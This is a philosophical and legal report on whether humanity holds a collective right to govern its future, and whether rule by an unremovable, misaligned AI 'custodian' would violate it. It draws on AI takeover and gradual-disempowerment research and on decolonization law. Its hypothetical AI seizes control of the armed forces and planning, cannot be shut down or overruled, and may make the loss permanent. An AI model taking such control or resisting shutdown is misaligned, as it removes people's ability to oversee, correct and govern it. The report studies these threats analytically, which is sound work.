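# Humanity's right to govern its shared future, and whether life under AI control would violate it

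## What is AI custody, and what is humanity said to lose under it?

Collective self-determination is a group's governing of its own affairs and future without outside rule. International law recognizes a right of peoples to self-determination, and colonized peoples relied on that right when they claimed independence. Whether humanity as a whole has a comparable right is a less familiar question. Research on advanced artificial intelligence has made it more pressing, because some researchers think AI systems could one day take control of civilization while leaving most people alive, perhaps even well off. In this report, "AI custody" means a condition in which humans survive, but an AI system they cannot remove or overrule decides the course of their civilization.

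In the mildest version of AI custody, one AI system runs the economy, security and long-term planning for the whole world. It commands the armed forces and decides which industries get energy, whether people will ever live on another planet, and whether anyone may build a second system like it. Nobody can switch it off, replace it or outvote it. Otherwise life goes on much as before. People choose their jobs and partners, keep or leave their religion, and debate local matters such as the date of the summer festival. Food is plentiful and the streets are safe.

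The case is not a forecast. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe something very close to it, in which humanity is numerous and prosperous but no longer has any influence over where civilization goes. They warn that many scenarios of this kind depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a harsher outcome, in which citizens struggle for basic autonomy under AI-run states that have abandoned human interests. The milder case is more useful for a moral question because it involves no cruelty or deprivation, so if custody still wrongs anyone, the wrong must lie in something else.

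### The terms

The system in the case is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behavior without any hostility, and that control over resources may help a system achieve a goal that has nothing to do with power. Suppose the makers wanted general prosperity but trained the system on industrial output, which became its only goal. Such a system might have no reason to interfere with anyone's marriage or parish, so long as these did not get in the way of the factories.

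Handing decisions to a machine becomes custody when people lose the means of revising the arrangement. A central bank sets interest rates by methods that most voters could not explain, but this is only delegation, because a parliament can rewrite the bank's charter. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise locate the danger in losing the means of revision, not in AI performing tasks that people used to perform. Their term, permanent human disempowerment, is narrower than custody, since it also requires that no realistic way of restoring human influence will ever exist again. A custody that collapsed after sixty years would fall outside their definition, but it would still have been custody. A temporary condition can still be wrong while it lasts, as colonial rule was.

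People in the case keep their local freedoms, such as the choice of work, family, religion and friends. Some of these freedoms are collective, since the town decides together about its festival. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) defines collective self-governance as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community", where the community may be anything from a small locality to human societies at large. By that definition the town still governs itself, within limits that it did not set. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats control as having levels, so that an entity can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Under custody, people instead keep control over festivals and careers but lose it at the highest level, where Chin and colleagues locate humanity's "collective capacity to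 set and reset goals".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, rather than one its members hold individually. Its first example is the right of a nation or a people to be self-determining, which does not break down into each member's right to run his or her own life. People can also have individual rights because they belong to a group, such as a student's right to use the university library or a citizen's right to vote. The distinction matters for AI custody because everyone could keep the right to vote while the voters as a body governed nothing, if the parliament they elected every four years decided nothing important.

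The remaining terms are harm and wrong. A harm makes someone worse off, while a wrong violates a claim that someone holds, whether or not it leaves them worse off. A baker who wins customers from the shop across the road by making better bread harms his rival but does not wrong her. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) discusses an example of a wrong without a harm, from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home with burglary keys that do not damage the locks, puts on lint-free pajamas and a hairnet, and takes a nap in your bed. He has clearly wronged you, even though you have lost nothing.

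One common explanation of why an act wrongs you, which David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, is that it goes against some interest of yours. This makes the nap puzzling, since it seems to set back none of your interests. Owens answers that you have a special interest in being able to decide, by giving or refusing consent, whether the act counts as a wrong. Healey finds this empty. To him, it is like saying that Y wrongs X, who lives on another continent, by singing a nursery rhyme, because X has an interest in Y's not singing. Nobody can see how the singing makes X's life worse. Healey thinks interests and wrongs can be linked indirectly, and illustrates this with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Your interests in privacy and autonomy give you good reason to reject a rule that lets strangers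 use your bed. So you can legitimately expect strangers to stay out, and the napper wrongs you by disregarding that expectation, even if the nap sets back none of your interests.

Healey is writing about one person wronging another. It is far from certain that the same structure holds for groups, but if it does, humanity could have a complaint against its custodian even if everyone were prosperous and safe.

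### Three other complaints about the same case

Someone may recoil from the custody case for reasons other than the collective loss. The essay *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* lists an individual's loss of agency, some people imposing their will on others, and humanity's loss of the ability to steer its future as different types of disempowerment. Changing the details of the case and seeing which objections still apply helps to tell them apart.

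People might be worse off under the system, because its goals are not theirs and the factories would eventually need the farmland. This could easily be true of a real misaligned AI, but the objection would not apply to a custodian that delivered better results than human governments. Stilz (2015) separates welfare from self-rule in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, which asks why ending colonial rule was morally required. She argues that a colonial government that protected its subjects' most basic rights would still deny them self-rule. In her terms, citizens are not just "takers", who receive whatever their institutions deliver. They also have an interest in being "makers", who decide together how to order their common life.

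A different worry is that people would stop running their own lives. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who are tired of making decisions and let an AI pick their dinner, their dates, their job and their vote. Some of this is already observable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority figure, and assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. The paper measures individual empowerment, and people under AI custody would score well on that measure because they would still choose their own partners and careers, even though they had lost their say over civilization. Conversely, people who asked a chatbot whom to marry might still be able to vote to shut down the company that runs it. But *When Autonomy Breaks* argues that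 citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely, and if that is right, a deep enough loss of personal autonomy would also end collective self-government.

The hardest complaint to keep separate concerns the master's whim. A slave whose master happens to be kind is still a slave, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this condition domination, and they count it as unfreedom even when the master never interferes. Everyone in the custody case is in something like the slave's position, since every local freedom lasts only as long as the system leaves it alone. But each person has this complaint singly. A lone castaway on an island that the system controlled would have it too. Now suppose that the system's design made interference in private life impossible, and that everyone knew this. The whim complaint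 would lose most of its force as far as jobs, partners and religion go, and humanity would be no closer to deciding its own future. (A republican could reply that the system dominates humanity as a group as well. That reply offers a reason why custody violates a collective right, so it already assumes that there is such a right.)

Under AI custody, even with high living standards, free private choices and no interference, human beings would have no way to decide together that civilization should change course and then make it do so. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, as Chin and colleagues summarize him: AI systems may exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. He calls the third disenfranchisement, which is close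 to the loss described here, though naming the loss does not establish that it is a wrong.

### The argument in five steps

To get from the missing power to a wrong against humanity takes an argument of roughly this form:

1. Peoples have a right to govern themselves.
2. A right of this kind can belong to a group as a group.
3. Humanity is a group of the kind that can hold it.
4. AI custody violates that right.
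5. The violation does not reduce to wrongs against individual people.

The first two claims have a long literature behind them, but the rest of the argument extends them to new cases. Stilz writes about colonies, and the encyclopedia's examples are groups such as nations, churches and corporations. So a defender has to show both that what holds in these cases also holds for a whole species and that it holds against a machine ruler, and either step can fail without the other.

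The self-determination of peoples is well established in law. Stilz cites the United Nations Charter and the two human rights covenants of 1966, both of which proclaim that "all peoples have the right of self-determination". The content of the right is less settled. She lists disputes over who the "self" is, whether the right requires democracy, and whether it covers minorities inside a state or only overseas dependencies. The next question is what the right forbids and what it allows, because if it forbids only overseas empires of the old European kind, it will not apply to an AI system.

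Whether groups can hold such rights depends on whether a group can have a right that none of its members has alone. Some sceptics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say it cannot, arguing that only individuals literally reason and decide. Defenders disagree about whether the right belongs to the group as a single entity or to its members jointly.

The argument seems most open to challenge where it claims that humanity is the kind of group that can hold rights. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Peter French's distinction between aggregates, such as the people standing at a bus stop, and organizations with rules, offices and decision procedures, such as the Red Cross. Chin and colleagues say that humanity has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, which makes it seem closer to an aggregate. Even ordinary peoples are difficult to define. The political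 philosopher David Miller argues that Kantian theories collapse into nationalism if they define a people by its shared culture, and into voluntarism if they define it by its members' affirmation of their regime. Humanity has neither one culture nor one regime to affirm, so it is unclear what would make it a single holder of this right.

A critic could also argue that custody wrongs each people separately, and that humanity as a whole is not a right-holder. The system in the case has ended self-rule for Kenya, Portugal and everyone else, so the critic would count one violation for each people and no further violation against humanity. A defender of the humanity-wide claim has to identify a wrong that this count omits.

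Whether custody violates the right depends in part on whether rule by an outsider is wrong in itself or only when the outsider rules badly. It also depends on whether humanity has any control over its future now, because a custodian can hardly take away a power that nobody has. There must also be someone who can violate the right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nation's right of self-determination is most obviously directed at other nations, which have matching duties to respect it. An AI system is not a nation, and it is unclear whether software can owe anybody a duty.

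The remaining step is irreducibility. The natural way to test it is to remove every wrong against a particular person and see whether anything is left. Low welfare, lost autonomy and exposure to a master's whim are fairly easy to remove by changing the case. It is much harder to remove a fourth individual complaint, that each person has lost an equal say in how the world is run. A say, like a vote, is something one person can have and be angry about losing. Perhaps the collective loss is just that complaint multiplied by eight billion. If so, the other four steps could all be true and custody would still be an enormous number of familiar wrongs rather than a distinct one.

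## Does humanity control its future now, and what would losing control mean?

Some people doubt that humanity has any control over its future that AI custody could take away. Nobody voted for the industrial revolution, and no world parliament has ever chosen a direction for civilization. How strong this objection is depends on what losing control would mean, and researchers describe that loss in quite different ways.

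### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales starts from two ordinary senses of "power". One person has power over another if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. Power to do things is a person's own capacity to act, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a good life.

Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. An AI system that forced people to work in its mines, for example, would dominate them.

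Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to get food and shelter, form friendships and make meaningful lives. It can happen without anyone giving them orders. If an AI system bought so much land and energy that farmers could no longer afford to grow food, it would incapacitate people it had never dealt with.

Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when it loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilization. In one of Bales's examples, AI systems spread through the Milky Way and build a civilization there, while humanity keeps most of Earth's resources. People might run their own planet very well and still have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy.

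The people in the custody case have food, safety, work and friends, so the system has not incapacitated them. It is less clear whether the system dominates them. Bales counts the mere ability to control people as power over them, and a system that commands every army has that ability. But this is the complaint about the master's whim again, and the people would still be disenfranchised if the case were changed to meet that complaint. In a footnote, Bales describes a very similar case, a single society of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control.

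Humanity could lose collective self-determination without being disenfranchised in Bales's sense. In that sense, humanity keeps its influence as long as humans play a central role in shaping civilization, whether through a democratic vote or a single dictator's whims. A human emperor of the world would therefore leave humanity enfranchised, even though almost all of its eight billion members had lost their say. Someone who claims a right of self-government for humanity presumably wants more than that. AI custody takes away both human influence and collective self-determination, so we cannot tell from that case alone which of them matters.

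Bales thinks disenfranchisement might be just in a society that already included AI systems with moral status, if their numbers gave them more influence. It would not follow that people should welcome that prospect while they can still decide whether to build the systems.

An AI system can be very capable without disenfranchising anyone. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and power to act, and so do the patients who recover. Bales thinks the danger comes mainly from systems with broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. Control of civilization would be of little use for advising on a single stock trade within one minute, but it might be very useful for making as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method. The custodian's goal of industrial output is much more like the second task.

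This makes the mild version of custody less stable than it looks. A system with an unbounded goal has a reason to take the farmland and the power stations too. Bales suggests two reasons why AI systems might still leave people enough to live on. The systems may have some slight concern for human flourishing, or people may have weapons so destructive that Earth is not worth a fight. Under custody people have no such weapons, because the system commands the armed forces. So the mild version could hardly last unless the system also had at least a little regard for human beings.

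### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. It suggests that this dependence may be the more important reason, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

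In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP. Around 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Once AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. As wages disappear, most people lose their influence over what firms produce.

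States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison supports the claim that states tend to become less answerable as they need their people less, but it can't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all. Even an oil monarchy needs human guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and an automated security force would remove that check too.

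Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how destructive a successful creed could be. If AI systems wrote, selected and read most of what circulated, a creed could spread even if its human followers did not survive.

If the economy stops providing for people, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would deal with the poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as shifting the burden, because the alignment of the economy would then depend on the alignment of the state, which is under pressures of its own.

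The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of influence shrinks. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. The economy booms, but a growing part of it serves purposes unrelated to humans. The paper compares the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, or live under laws they cannot understand and a state that treats their participation as a security risk. The custody case is a nearly complete form of relative disempowerment and involves no absolute disempowerment.

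Part of this argument had already appeared in 2023 in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, whose examples of AI agents included AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to the language model GPT-4 to carry out a task. The paper distinguishes between all humans losing power and power concentrating in a small "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors. Humans could lose power in one step, if a society put a system in charge of its tax policy. They could also lose it gradually, if separate groups each delegated a little more and none of them found the collective risk large enough to worry about. According to the paper, neither course is inevitable, since both consist of human decisions.

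It also adds a requirement that the custody case makes easy to miss. Drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar, the paper argues that people govern themselves only if they understand why decisions are made, and that when they do not, their consent loses its moral effect. By that standard a population could stop governing itself while its representatives still signed every law. (Whether people could rightfully consent to custody in the first place is a separate problem.)

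Gradual disempowerment does not have to end in custody. In an economy of millions of competing AI systems, there may be no single system that decides where civilization goes, and humanity could lose its influence without anyone else gaining overall control. A right against rule by outsiders fits the custody case fairly naturally, but it is much less clear that it covers a world where people have no influence and nobody rules.

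### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues complain that researchers discuss losing control at length without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A lottery winner did not control her win, because she could not have won reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. On this account, people do not need to control every AI system to control their future. They can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

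To be in control, an entity must meet four requirements, which Chin and colleagues take largely from cybernetics and management theory. Humanity doesn't fit them easily, because it has no central authority, nobody designed a mechanism for steering it, and its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do. But Chin and colleagues find that humanity meets all four at least partly, and it is possible to work out how custody would affect each.

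**Setting and resetting goals.** People need to be able to change their goals as well as set them. A job applicant who fails often enough, for example, may stop looking for work and take early retirement. As examples of humanity setting goals, Chin and colleagues cite the United Nations development goals, the Kyoto Protocol and, from earlier times, the slow spread of religions. Under AI custody, the UN General Assembly could still meet and vote for a goal for the next century. But a goal has to be plausibly attainable, and one that the custodian opposed would not be, so on the largest questions people would have only wishes. If civilization's course turned out badly, they could not choose another.

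A system that pursues a goal needs a **working control loop**. It has to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again, as a thermostat does. The paper's clearest human example is the ozone layer. People detected that CFC emissions were thinning it, agreed to ban the chemicals, and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually been recovering. Under AI custody, people might have better data than ever and could even decide something together in a world referendum, but the loop would break at the intervention step whenever the custodian disagreed.

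The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used the term "requisite variety" for having enough different responses to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that cannot cope with a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. In a democracy, a procedure for removing dangerous leaders before their term ends adds variety. Humanity's variety has come mostly from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues worry that this variety is already shrinking, and cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025. That figure covers only one market, so it is at most an early sign. Custody would reduce variety much further, because one system's mistakes would affect everyone and people would have no response to the custodian itself, even though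 they would need that response most.

**Alignment of the parts.** A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but their goals outside work need not match its own. For humanity, the concern is that some part of the system starts to change what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. One experiment on one platform doesn't show that a feed can change humanity's goals, but it does show that a filter can change political opinions without making any argument. Under custody, the most powerful part of civilization would aim at industrial output, and people would get what they wanted only where their wishes coincided with that aim.

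Under an AI custodian, outcomes might often match what humanity wants, but humanity could still lack control even if its every wish were satisfied. Suppose humanity wants to be prosperous, and the custodian makes it prosperous. If people would have been prosperous whatever they did, then by Chin and colleagues' definition they have no more control over their prosperity than over the sunrise.

In a variant of this case, the custodian asks a world assembly once a year what civilization should aim for. It carries out the answer faithfully, although nothing obliges it to and nobody could stop it if it refused. People now set goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them, so they seem to be in control, perhaps more so than today. Their success depends on the custodian's continued willingness, but every company's success likewise depends on the willingness of its employees,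 and Chin and colleagues count companies as being in control. The case is still odd because people get their way only with the custodian's permission, and a definition based on setting and achieving goals does not obviously account for that.

### When is the loss permanent?

How much influence people have lost is a separate question from how long the loss lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss permanent when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains, a test that concerns only duration. Chin and colleagues report that Stix and colleagues similarly propose classifying losses of control by severity and persistence. Chin and colleagues themselves think it matters most whether a failure is recoverable.

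The custody case is severe by design, but its description does not settle whether custody is permanent. If the custodian's chips wear out and only human engineers know how to run the plants that make replacements, those engineers have a way to restore human influence, even if it would take years of quietly refusing to run the plants. They would not have this option if the custodian designed its own chips and built them with its own robots. Both cases begin with humanity under custody, and the people living in them may not be sure which one they are in.

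The test depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". A revolt with one chance in a million of success does not, but it is hard to say where the line falls. It is also unclear how the test applies to a custodian that might one day choose to hand power back. Human influence could then return, but not through anything people could do. The test makes more sense if the means have to be people's own, because otherwise a prisoner whose jailer might relent would count as having a way out.

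*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests why people who lose influence might also lose the means to regain it. People have usually recovered power through strikes, votes and uprisings, which work largely because those in power need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If nobody needed people in these roles, they would lose both their influence and these ways of recovering it.

### Did humanity ever have control?

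Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the view that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Plenty of history supports this view. A handful of officials decided in secret to build the atomic bomb. Financial crises have ruined people who had never heard of the assets involved. Humanity's course seems to result from markets, rivalry between great powers, and luck.

Some theorists doubt that anyone could control a political system, even in principle. Watson and Brezovec (2025), as Chin and colleagues describe their work, see political systems as "turbulent ecologies" that outsiders can disturb but never command. They recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works and intervening in ways that suit its logic. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they call control. If someone understands a system well enough to reliably get the outcome she wants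 by acting on it, it is hard to see what else control would require. And without a word like "control", nobody could describe the difference between a government that can bring down inflation and one that cannot.

They also point out that control is never total. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling every sheep. A history full of accidents therefore shows that humanity has poor control over its future, but it may still have some.

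These replies work well against the theory that nobody controls anything. They are less convincing against a historian who accepts that shepherds and central banks control things but doubts that humanity ever does. A defender can answer her with the protection of the ozone layer and a short list of treaties and other agreements, but some of these are weak examples. Adopting development goals, for instance, shows that humanity can set goals, but it remains to be seen whether anyone reliably achieves them. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the broader historical point that even the most abhorrent regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. But people can have some leverage because they are needed and still not govern, like serfs whose lords needed the harvest.

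If control means actually steering civilization, the objection is mostly right. Humanity does this rarely and badly, so a custodian that ended it would take away little. The loss would still be real, because humanity would need the custodian's permission to make another agreement like the one on ozone, but it is a weak basis for a grave complaint.

Humanity may be able to control its future without actually doing so. Human beings currently hold all the armies, factories and laboratories, so if they agreed on a new course for civilization, no outsider could stop them. A historian will object that reaching agreement is the difficulty, and that any crowd could act together if its members agreed. Commuters on a platform could form a choir if they all decided to and learned the parts, but it would be strange to say that they can sing as a choir now. How far this comparison holds depends partly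 on whether humanity could ever organize itself into a single agent.

Even if humanity lacks the capacity to control its future now, it might acquire it. Chin and colleagues note that landing a person on the moon was implausible for most of history but had become a plausible goal by the middle of the twentieth century. Institutions for making decisions together may improve as well. A guardian who kept a child from ever coming of age would take something from her, even though she had never run her own life. AI control could likewise take from humanity a power it was still developing. Bales's definition allows for this, because it measures the loss against the influence humanity would otherwise have had. But the size of the loss then depends on a guess about that influence, and someone who expects humanity to keep stumbling from crisis to crisis will think the loss small.

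Humanity is also independent in the sense that nobody outside it is in charge of it. It can be independent without being organized or even competent. A ship that has lost its rudder goes where the wind takes it, but its crew are in a different position from a crew whose ship has been boarded and is now steered by pirates. Storms, plagues and market crashes ruin human plans, but nobody rules humanity through them. A market has no aim of its own for civilization, and today's markets still consist largely of what people choose to buy and sell. Humanity can therefore be independent even if the objection that it never had control is correct.

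Great powers are a harder case for the claim that humanity is independent. A farmer in Kenya has no say in what the American or Chinese government decides, and it may be little comfort to him that the people who decide are human. For him, and for many whole peoples, the change to AI custody could be smaller than it sounds. The claim means that humanity's rulers today are themselves human, and it does not imply that any particular people is free of rule by others. Those rulers also still depend on human soldiers and taxpayers, which has given the people under them some chance of removing them.

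A custodian would end this independence on its first day, however orderly or chaotic humanity had been before, and even if it listened to people. People who sent their goals to the annual assembly and saw them carried out would be steering civilization more effectively than any earlier generation, but under an authority they could not remove. Anyone who says these people have lost control must mean that they have lost their independence. A critic may well answer that independence is not worth much without the ability to steer, and that competent steering is a good thing to get in exchange.

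## What does the right of peoples to self-determination forbid and allow?

Colonial powers often defended their rule in similar terms, claiming to govern competently where their subjects could not yet do so themselves. International law accepted this defense for much of the world in 1919, but by 1960 most states had rejected it. The legal texts from those decades and the court opinions that later applied them show fairly precisely which kinds of outside rule a people may refuse and on what terms it may accept a status short of independence.

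### From the Charter to the covenants

The United Nations Charter of 1945 named respect for the self-determination of peoples as one of the organization's purposes, but it did not require any empire to give up its colonies. Article 73 only obliged the states that ran "non-self-governing territories" to develop self-government there, with no deadline, and to send the UN regular information about economic, social and educational conditions.

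On December 14, 1960, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which 43 African and Asian countries had sponsored. The United Nations' account of the resolution and debate, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, gives the vote as 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The resolution describes "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" as a denial of human rights. It declares that all peoples may freely determine their political status, and it calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples "without any conditions or reservations". It sets no deadline, and the Assembly rejected, by 47 to 29, a Soviet amendment calling for every colony to be independent by the end of 1961.

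General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but the two human rights covenants of 1966 are treaties. Their shared first article repeats the right almost word for word from Resolution 1514 and adds that nobody may deprive a people of its means of subsistence. In 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (Resolution 2625). Under the declaration, every state has a duty to respect the right and to refrain from forcible action that takes it away. The declaration also protects the territory of existing states whose governments represent the whole population, so the right is not a general license for regions to secede.

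### Outside rule and home rule

The right has an external side, which concerns a people's status in relation to the rest of the world, such as whether it has its own state, and an internal side, which concerns how it governs itself. A United Nations study of the right discusses a people's international status and its internal political system under separate headings.

A people can have external self-determination without the internal kind, or the reverse. Citizens of an independent country under a homegrown dictator have only external self-determination, while the inhabitants of a colony with an elected council may have considerable internal self-determination. If the distinction carried over to humanity as a whole, a human emperor of the world would take away its internal self-determination but not the external kind, because no outsider would be in charge. An AI custodian that let people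 elect local governments would do roughly the opposite. This is one reason to think that custody and tyranny are different wrongs, even when the tyrant is a much worse ruler.

The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019) is the most detailed judicial treatment of a colony's rights. Britain governed the Chagos islands, in the Indian Ocean, as part of its colony of Mauritius. In 1964 the United States became interested in putting military facilities on Diego Garcia, the largest island. The premier of Mauritius preferred to lease the islands rather than give them up. British ministers concluded that if he refused to give them up, Britain would have to detach them by force and pay compensation. At a meeting in London in September 1965, he and three colleagues accepted the separation in principle, in exchange for up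 to £3 million and the return of the islands once nobody needed the facilities. Britain turned the islands into a new colony that November and removed the remaining inhabitants over the following years. Mauritius became independent without them in 1968.

The Court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius. It found that self-determination was already part of customary law at the time, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also found that the right covered the colony's whole territory, so Britain could detach part of it only if the people freely and genuinely agreed. The Court found that the ministers' agreement did not meet this test, noting that their colony was under the authority of the government that wanted the islands.

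The Chagos islanders lost their homes, but the Court treated their resettlement as a matter of individual human rights and left it to the General Assembly. The right to self-determination that Britain had breached belonged to the people of Mauritius, most of whom had never lived on the islands. The Court found this breach without looking for a personal loss to each Mauritian. It did not itself contrast the people's right with the islanders' individual rights, and a sceptic could reply that every Mauritian lost a small say over what happened to the islands.

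The Court also held that a state owes the duty to respect self-determination to every other state as well as to the people concerned. Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes*, Latin for "toward everyone". If a state denies a people self-determination, every other state therefore has a legal interest in the matter. In the Chagos case, the Court said that all UN members must help to complete decolonization.

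Five years later the Court applied the right to a military occupation, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2024), which concerns the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. It said that self-determination is a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation, meaning that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. The Court considered four elements of the right: the integrity of a people's territory, protection against acts aimed at dispersing the population, sovereignty over natural resources, and the freedom to determine political status and pursue development. It found that Israel's policies impeded all four and that its presence in the territory was unlawful. It also said that other states must not recognize the situation as legal or help to maintain it. The judges were more divided than they had been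 over Chagos. Becker's *Introductory Note to Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices* gives the vote on unlawful presence as 11 to 4.

One participant in the proceedings argued that the right to self-determination is relative, and that the Court should ask whether Palestinians had exercised it at the expense of Israel's legitimate security needs. The Court answered that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and that the right cannot depend on conditions set by the occupier. By analogy, an AI custodian could not justify its rule by promising to hand back control once people had proved themselves peaceful, because the custodian would have set that condition itself.

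The Court also wrote that Israel's policies had repercussions for the Palestinian people as a whole, in addition to the injury to individuals. Neither opinion comes closer to describing a wrong done to a group. But the Court traced those repercussions to violations of individual rights, such as freedom of movement, so the passage does not show that a people could suffer such an injury while its members' own rights remained intact. The Court quoted the UN Human Rights Committee, which considers self-determination important because individual rights cannot be guaranteed without it. If that were the whole reason, the right would have little purpose under a custodian that guaranteed every individual right perfectly. (The custodian could not guarantee quite all of them, because one of the covenants includes each citizen's right to take part in public affairs.)

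How far the right extends beyond colonies is disputed. Klabbers (2019) argued that the Chagos opinion limits it to decolonization, with a narrow exception for gross oppression. In other cases, he thought, it is mostly a right to be heard and taken seriously when one's fate is affected. The 2024 opinion conflicts with part of this reading, because it applied the right in full to an occupation. If people under AI custody had only a right to be heard, a custodian could satisfy it by consulting a world assembly every year. A defender of humanity's claim therefore has to argue that custody is more like a colony or an occupation than like the position of a minority inside a state. The comparison seems fairly good, because the custodian governs the entire population and the population has no part in choosing it.

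### Rule as a sacred trust

States once wrote custody over whole peoples into international law. After the First World War, the victors took over territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost, without formally annexing them. Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". Under this mandate system, a state governed each territory on the League's behalf and reported to it every year. Former Ottoman lands such as Iraq and Syria could expect independence after supervision. South Africa, by contrast, could govern neighboring South West Africa, a former German colony, as an integral part of its own territory.

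In ordinary law, a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, and the beneficiary can take a bad trustee to court. The peoples under mandate had no such remedy. They could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about.

After 1945 the UN replaced the mandates with trusteeship. The Charter named self-government or independence as a goal, and a Trusteeship Council heard petitions from inhabitants and sent missions to inspect conditions. Eleven territories came under the system, and the last, Palau, left it in 1994. South Africa refused to put South West Africa under trusteeship, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice declared its presence there illegal. South Africa stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990, despite the ruling, an armed independence movement and pressure from other governments.

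Resolution 1514 rejected the premise of the sacred trust. Its third paragraph forbids states to use any lack of preparation among a people as a "pretext for delaying independence". According to the United Nations account of the debate, Britain, Australia and New Zealand defended colonialism as a necessary transitional phase, always to be judged by what would best suit the interests of the people concerned. Australia added that without its administration the people of eastern New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of advancement. These arguments defend rule by a benevolent custodian. Australia and Britain abstained from the vote, but New Zealand voted for the resolution.

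Reading "pretext" as a ban on only dishonest excuses fits badly with the demand, two paragraphs later, for a transfer of power without conditions. Under that reading, a people that really was unprepared might have to wait.

Even defenders of colonial rule in 1960 did not claim it should last. The British delegate accepted that colonialism, in the sense of the permanent subjection of one people to another, was out of date, and the American delegate said that responsibility for dependent territories could only be temporary. The law of military occupation has the same limit. The Court's 2024 opinion explains that an occupier must administer the territory for the benefit of the local population, and that the law tolerates its authority only as a temporary response to military necessity. The occupier gains no title to the territory, however long it stays. It owes the population good government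 in any case, so governing well does not earn it a right to remain.

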